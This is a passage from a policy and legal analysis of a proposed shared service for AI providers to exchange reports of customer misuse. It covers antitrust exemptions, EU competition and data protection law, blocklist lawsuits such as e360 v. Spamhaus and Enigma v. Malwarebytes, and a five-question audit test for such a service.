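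The proposal has support from both parties. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) names seven more House members as sponsors and 14 organisations as supporters, of which Google is the only leading AI developer. The announcement also mentions existing bodies through which companies could share information, including the Frontier Model Forum, so the exemption would not require a new service.

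### The dispute over an exemption

Schnabel and Crane argue that AI companies need a law because the existing ways to get antitrust guidance are too slow. A company can ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may need to call a competitor the same day, and a busy researcher may not bother if the company's lawyers have to approve the call first. Start-ups have less money for legal review.

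They have an interest in the outcome, since they developed an earlier version of the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. They also acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Much of their evidence for the effect of antitrust law comes from companies' public appeals and their employees' off-the-record remarks, and they cite no case in which regulators sued companies for sharing security threats. A company that does not want to help its competitors can blame the law. Encode AI, an advocacy group, gives this as a reason to support the bill, arguing that with an exemption companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

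The argument about speed is also weaker for a permanent service than for an urgent call between researchers. The service would have fixed rules about what members share and how they use it. Its founders could submit those rules to the DOJ once and wait several months for an answer, after which members could exchange thousands of reports under them. A favourable letter would not stop private lawsuits, but it would help show that members had acted openly and with a legitimate purpose. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

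Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also preferred guidance to an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, published seven of their answers anonymously on 17 November. Four favoured agency guidance without an exemption, two thought existing law was enough, and one would accept either guidance or an exemption. One of the four said that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition. Another thought new technology might soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies could change their guidance more easily.

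However, the Chamber had asked about companies agreeing to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. An expert who opposes an exemption for such agreements might still accept one for sharing a scammer's phone number. The expert who cited the engineers' case was worried about regulators trading competition for safety, a trade-off that would rarely arise if companies only exchanged threat information.

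Critics in Washington, too, have mostly objected to slowdowns. In September, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a similar view within the administration. "Moat-digging" implies that the companies want to protect themselves from new competitors.

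Yet according to Schnabel and Crane, the same administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. This suggests it objects less to sharing threat information than to joint limits on products. The Schiff-Banks bill covers both, which may make information sharing, the less controversial part, harder to pass.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies until Washington provides better leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption written for emergencies could also help large companies control the market. The concern applies less to a service that publishes its criteria, has outside reviewers and cannot tell members whom to serve.

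Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that states can allow AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long let states replace competition with regulation, but a state must make its policy clear and actively supervise the companies, so it could not simply announce that AI providers may ban customers together. A service that only shares information would probably not need that much supervision.

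For everyday misuse, a short statement from the DOJ and FTC might help more than the bill as written. It could cover scams as well as national security threats, and confirm that AI providers may exchange evidence of fraud if each decides for itself how to respond. A statute would protect providers better against private lawsuits, but only if Congress added ordinary fraud to the risks the bill covers.

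### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, and they seek to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the suit focuses on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement. The plaintiffs say the coordination began to form in July, when senior employees at several companies signed a statement about the pressure not to slow down alone.

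The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between competitors to slow down, which they say would give subscribers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Amodei had anticipated some of this difficulty and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for a waiver.

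None of these claims concerns sharing signals about misuse. To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies' public statements and other contacts amounted to an agreement, not just similar opinions. A ruling would not settle whether one provider may send another a scammer's phone number, but it could make lawyers nervous about any meeting between the same companies. A misuse service should therefore keep its work separate, and its meetings should have a written agenda, include security staff instead of product managers, and exclude discussion of release dates.

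### European rules on exchanging information

A US exemption would not protect a service in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Competitors can engage in a concerted practice without reaching an agreement, for example by revealing their plans to each other so that none has to guess what the others will do. A single meeting can be enough. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

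The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat the exchange of future prices or production plans as especially serious. Under the guidelines, the assessment of other exchanges depends partly on the kind of information and the structure of the market. Old or combined figures are usually safer to share than recent details about individual companies. Companies that must share sensitive information can use an independent third party or a "clean team", a small group that has no part in setting prices or planning products. An AI service could have its outside reviewers handle this information.

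In 2006 the EU's highest court ruled on something similar to a shared list of risky customers, a Spanish register through which lenders exchanged information about borrowers' debts and missed payments. It held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot see which other lender supplied the information, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. A shared service for AI providers could hide which provider made a report and admit small developers on equal terms. But it could not change how few companies develop leading AI models, so it would have to show more carefully that sharing did not weaken competition.

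European law is much stricter about joint bans. Three Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange company that competed with them, and one of the banks argued that Akcenta was operating illegally. In 2013 the EU court ruled that whether Akcenta was operating illegally made no difference to whether the agreement broke competition law, because public authorities are responsible for enforcing the law. If AI providers agreed to ban a rival accused of distillation, they would have trouble defending the agreement on the ground that the rival had broken the rules first.

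Companies can defend a restrictive agreement under Article 101 by showing that it brings benefits that consumers share, that each restriction is necessary, and that enough competition remains. Preventing fraud could count as a benefit, but a shared ban would be hard to justify as necessary if a list that each provider used at its own discretion would prevent nearly as much. Companies normally have to assess this themselves, though they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question. Sharing personal details in the reports would also have to comply with the EU's data protection rules.

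## Lawsuits from listed parties and data protection law

A listed party can also sue because a listing is false or has driven away customers. Email marketers have sued blocklist operators since 2000, but the best-known cases ended without a ruling on whether the listings were justified. In Europe, data protection law gives people further rights over reports about them, even when the reports are true.

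### e360 v. Spamhaus

e360 Insight was a small email marketing company that David Linhardt ran from Wheeling, Illinois. Spamhaus added it to its register of known spam operations. In 2006 e360 sued Spamhaus in an Illinois court for defamation and for interfering with its existing contracts and future business. Spamhaus had the case moved to a federal court and argued that US courts had no jurisdiction over it. It then withdrew its answer and stopped defending itself, "for reasons that remain unclear", according to the final appeal ruling, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (Hamilton, 2011). Spamhaus (2011) blames a procedural blunder by its American lawyers.

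Judge Charles Kocoras entered a default judgment on 13 September 2006, accepting e360's factual claims because Spamhaus had not contested them. He awarded e360 $11,715,000 based on Linhardt's own sworn statement. Justia's *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The* shows that $9.25 million of this was for work e360 had hoped to get from prospective customers. Kocoras also ordered Spamhaus to delist e360 and publish a notice that it was not a spammer. Spamhaus refused, saying that a British organisation did not have to obey an Illinois court, according to BetaNews' *Spamhaus Won't Pay Alleged Spammer*.

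In October e360 asked the court to order the suspension of Spamhaus' domain name. Mail servers used that domain to look up the blocklist, so suspending it could have disabled the list for everyone. Judge Kocoras refused in *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2006). The two organisations that could have suspended the domain were not parties to the case, and nothing suggested that they were acting together with Spamhaus. Suspension would also have stopped all of Spamhaus' lawful work online.

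In August 2007 an appeals court upheld the default judgment but threw out the damages and the order to Spamhaus. It found that Linhardt's statement alone did not prove his losses, and that the order was too broad because e360 had claimed only that the original listing was false. CircleID's *Spamhaus Appeal* explains that Spamhaus could therefore list e360 again if it found new evidence.

e360 now had to prove only how much it had lost. Linhardt repeatedly failed to appear for questioning, and e360 named 16 new witnesses after the deadline. Its damages estimate rose from $11.7 million to $135 million, then fell to $122 million just before the trial and $30 million in closing argument. Kocoras excluded the late witnesses and rejected most of Linhardt's testimony. In June 2010 he awarded $27,002, which was one month's payments from three lost customers plus $1 for each of the other two claims.

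On 2 September 2011 the appeals court reduced the damages to $3 because the $27,000 was revenue and e360 had not shown how much of it would have been profit. Balasubramani reports in *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus* that Judge Richard Posner had called the case "totally irresponsible litigation" at the hearing.

The courts therefore decided that e360 had failed to prove its losses. Because of the default, they never tested the evidence that e360 was a spammer or decided whether Spamhaus had been right to list it. A company with better accounts and a more credible witness might have won far more. The appeals court said that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email", but only to explain why its staff would not know how much of e360's mail had been blocked, so the remark does not settle whether a list-keeper is responsible for what recipients do.

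### The suits against MAPS

Several years earlier, MAPS, which ran the Realtime Blackhole List, had wanted a court to rule on blocklists. Its website had a link labelled "How to Sue MAPS", according to Chief Marketer's *Cease Fire*. Companies sued in 2000, but MAPS did not get its ruling. The outcomes below come mainly from Internet News' *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS*, ClickZ's *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* and Computerworld's *E-mail marketer settles suit against MAPS*.

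| Company | First court order | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Yesmail, an email marketer | Temporarily stopped MAPS from listing it | Yesmail agreed in August 2000 to use only verified mailing lists |
| Harris Interactive, a polling company | Refused to make MAPS remove it | Harris dropped the case in September 2000 |
| Exactis, an email marketer that Experian later owned | Temporarily made MAPS remove it | A settlement in October 2001 limited MAPS' freedom to list it |
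| Media3, a hosting company | Refused to make MAPS remove it | MAPS removed it under a settlement in August 2001 |

A fifth company, Black Ice, was still suing MAPS in August 2001. The Exactis case came closest to what MAPS wanted, but both sides agreed that their settlement set no legal precedent. A former MAPS associate, writing in Spam Resource (2001), thought MAPS had wasted "the perfect test case".

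Harris also sued 12 internet providers. Chief Marketer's *Split Decision* reports that they had blocked its mail to about 2.7 million of its 6.6 million panel members. Naraine's *Jabs Traded, Slugfest Ends* (2000) reports that Harris dropped the case once AOL and Microsoft accepted its mail again, which let it reach 98.3% of the panel. MAPS kept Harris on its list for almost another year. Harris solved most of its problem by persuading AOL and Microsoft to reconsider, which would have been impossible if they had promised to follow the list.

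Harris also objected to how MAPS had investigated it. Martin Roth, who worked for another market research company, complained about mail from Harris, and MAPS assigned him to investigate because he was one of its volunteers. MAPS denied that the two companies were direct competitors. Even so, nobody should investigate their own complaint, and a service shared by AI providers could easily forbid it.

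Two of the four companies in the table won temporary orders within weeks, long before a judge could weigh all the evidence. An AI service should therefore be able to quickly suspend a single report across all its members.

### US protection for companies that block

Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives companies a defence that the courts never considered in the Spamhaus case. The first part protects a provider or user of an online service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The second part protects those who give others the technical means to do so. A mail provider that rejects spam can rely on the first part, and a blocklist operator can probably rely on the second. According to CircleID (2010), Spamhaus had a viable argument under Section 230. When e360 sued the internet provider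 Comcast for blocking its mail, Comcast used this defence and won.

Courts have limited the defence when a company blocks a competitor. Malwarebytes and Enigma both sell security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In October 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" and began quarantining two of Enigma's products. Enigma said Malwarebytes wanted to take its customers. Malwarebytes replied that Enigma's programs frightened people into buying them.

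In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (Schroeder and Rawlinson, 2019), a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that Section 230 does not protect blocking "driven by anticompetitive animus". The majority decided only that Enigma's allegation of this motive was enough for the case to continue, not that the allegation was true. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the statute contains no such exception and that only Congress could add one. *Section 230 Protects Classifying Non-Competitive Software as a Threat*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a later court still protected Malwarebytes when the company whose software it had flagged was not a competitor.

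The case returned to the appeals court in 2023, this time over the words Malwarebytes had used. The court held that "malicious" and "threat" were factual claims that could be false advertising, but that "potentially unwanted program" was too vague. In June 2024 the trial judge let the case continue (*Order Denying Defendant's Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

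Goldman, a law professor, argues in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that security companies will now be afraid to flag a competitor's product even when it is harmful. This is a serious drawback, because a competitor can easily allege a bad motive and keep a case going for years. But without the limit, a leading security company could disable a rival's product and no court could examine its reasons. AI developers have the same conflict of interest when they report a small rival for distillation.

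It has also become harder for defendants to end such a case early. In August 2026 the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled against Meta in a case about social media design. Technology companies that lose a Section 230 argument must now wait until the whole case ends before they can appeal, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The court covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

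Section 230 also fits AI accounts less well than spam. It protects restrictions on "material", and a mail provider that rejects spam is clearly restricting material. An AI provider that bans someone is mostly restricting that person's use of a tool, which a court might not treat as restricting material. The provision also protects the act of blocking more clearly than the accusation behind it. If a provider tells five competitors that a customer is a fraudster, the customer can argue that the provider's own words caused the harm. US defamation law would then matter more than Section 230, and the provider's best defence would be that its statement was true.

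### Dangaard v. Meta

In February 2022 adult performers sued Meta and the companies behind OnlyFans, a subscription site. They alleged that Meta employees had taken bribes to put performers who used rival sites on Meta's internal list of dangerous organisations and individuals. They also alleged that fingerprints of these performers' content were then added to GIFCT's industry database of terrorist material so that other platforms would suppress the content too.

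Judge William Alsup allowed the case to proceed so that the performers could look for evidence. In its motion to end the case, Meta (2024) said that there had been no bribes or misuse of the anti-terrorism tools, and that it had simply enforced its rules against linking to pornography, including links to OnlyFans.

On 23 September 2024 Alsup ruled for Meta and the OnlyFans companies. According to *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans ‘Blacklisted’ Certain Adult Performers from Social Media*, he wrote that the performers had had "ample opportunity" to find proof that Meta had classified them as terrorists, but had found none. They also had no evidence of the money they had lost, or that Meta knew about their contracts with rival sites. But he criticised Meta's "questionable recordkeeping" for its list.

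Nothing in the ruling suggests that anyone misused the shared database, but the case took two and a half years to reach this ruling, partly because people outside these companies cannot check whether they are on such a list. A service that keeps a dated record of every entry could answer the same accusation in days.

A lawsuit can also expose how a company detects misuse. That December, Alsup rejected Meta's request to keep some of its moderation policies and blocking statistics secret, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2024). AI providers should assume that a judge may make parts of their reports public.

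### European limits on sharing a suspicion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person and applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU. A report that links a phone number to suspected fraud is personal data. It remains personal data for a member that finds a match through private matching, because the member then knows which customer the report is about.

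The reporting provider, the service and each recipient all need a lawful basis for handling the report. The most likely one is "legitimate interests", which requires a company to show that it has a genuine interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the person's own interests do not outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, and a company can also rely on the interests of others, such as the providers it warns. But in a 2023 ruling on Facebook, the EU's highest court held that a private company cannot normally claim a legitimate interest in sharing data to help the police fight crime, because that purpose is unrelated to its business. Providers would therefore have a stronger claim to a legitimate interest if they shared reports to protect their own services and customers.

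The GDPR is stricter about data on criminal convictions and offences than about other personal data. A company may handle such data only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The regulation does not specify whether a private company's suspicion counts as such data, and national laws differ. The UK, which kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, expressly includes alleged offences but has an exception for anti-fraud organisations. Calling an offence a "breach of terms" might not exempt a company from the rule. In 2021 the EU court applied it to penalty points for drivers, although Latvian law classed the driving offences as administrative.

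Dutch banks share a register of people involved in fraud and similar incidents, under rules approved by the Dutch data protection authority. Before listing someone, a bank must have strong evidence and consider whether the listing would be disproportionate. Staff at another bank first see only that there is a match, and must ask their own security department for more information. Entries last at most eight years. The register is a closer legal model for AI providers than a spam blocklist, but a service covering the whole EU would have to satisfy each country's rules on offence data.

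### Telling suspects and correcting reports

A company that receives someone's personal data from a third party normally has to tell that person within a month. It must say where the data came from, why it has the data and how to object. People can also ask a company what data it holds about them and who has received it.

These duties conflict with an investigation. If a provider tells a scam group that a competitor has reported the group's phone numbers, the group can replace them within a day. The GDPR lets a recipient withhold the notice if giving it would seriously undermine the purpose of holding the data, but the recipient must still protect the person's interests, for example by publishing general information about the service. The provider that collected the data directly from its customer does not have this exception, so its privacy policy should say from the start that it may share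 reports of serious misuse. National laws can further limit people's rights to prevent crime, but a company cannot set such limits itself.

The exception is easiest to defend during an investigation. A provider could delay the notice, record the reason, and review the delay every month. Once the provider has banned the customer, the customer knows something is wrong, so the case for hiding the existence of a report is much weaker. The provider may still have good reason to hide how it detected the misuse. In a 2025 credit scoring case involving a similar conflict over trade secrets, the EU court ruled that a company can give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

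People can have inaccurate data corrected, and can ask a company to restrict its use of the data while it checks a complaint. A company that corrects or deletes data must tell everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A shared service would struggle to rely on that exception, because it sends information to a known group of members.

The GDPR also restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Losing access to a model that a person's business depends on might qualify, though losing a chatbot used for recipes probably would not. A company may make such a decision only if the person's contract requires it, the law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on the contract or the person's agreement, the person must at least be able to have a human review the decision,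 give their side and contest the result.

A shared service could fall under this rule even if it never bans anyone. In 2023 the EU court ruled that when SCHUFA, a German company, produced a credit score for a bank, it was making an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on the score to refuse a loan. If an AI service sent out a risk score of 95 and nearly every member banned accounts above 90, a court could likewise treat the service as having made the decision. Having an employee click "approve" on every case would not help much unless the employee could examine the evidence and disagree.

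A person harmed by a mistake can claim compensation for distress as well as lost money. If several companies are responsible for the same damage, the person can recover the full amount from any one of them. Regulators can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The US rule on irrelevant personal details

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has a narrower rule for companies that share signs of a cyberattack. Before sharing, a company must check for and remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does this automatically. For example, under government guidance, a company reporting a targeted phishing email may share the sender's address, the harmful link and the text, but should normally leave out the recipients' names and addresses.

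The rule leaves the suspect's details in place and does not require anyone to notify the suspect. It would still be a sensible minimum for every report, including those on misuse that the Act does not cover, because chatbot conversations often contain details about victims. A romance scammer may have pasted in a widow's letters, her address and the name of her bank, none of which another provider needs in order to look for the scammer.

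### A test for an AI service

Before launch, and regularly afterwards, an outside reviewer could pick a report at random and ask five questions:

1. **Does it state facts and a level of confidence?** "On 3 March the user asked for 40 text messages in the name of a parcel company; an analyst has read the conversation and has moderate confidence that this is fraud" gives the provider something it can prove. "Malicious fraudster" gives a court an accusation to test.
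2. **Did each recipient make its own decision?** The members' own records should show this. If all of them banned the account within a minute, they were probably just following the service.
3. **Are the records complete?** They should show who sent the report, on what evidence and legal basis, who received it, and the reason for any delay in telling the customer. The provider should keep the underlying evidence for as long as the customer could bring a claim, with access limited to the people handling disputes, and then delete it.
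4. **Does a correction reach every recipient?** The reviewer can withdraw a report about a fictional account and measure how long the last member takes to lift its restrictions.
5. **Who answers for a mistake?** The members' contract can make the reporting provider responsible for the facts, each recipient for its own response, and the service for passing on corrections. A wrongly banned customer should not have to work out which of them failed. One named organisation, with a legal address in each region where the service operates, should accept the claim, pay any compensation and recover the money from whichever member was at fault.
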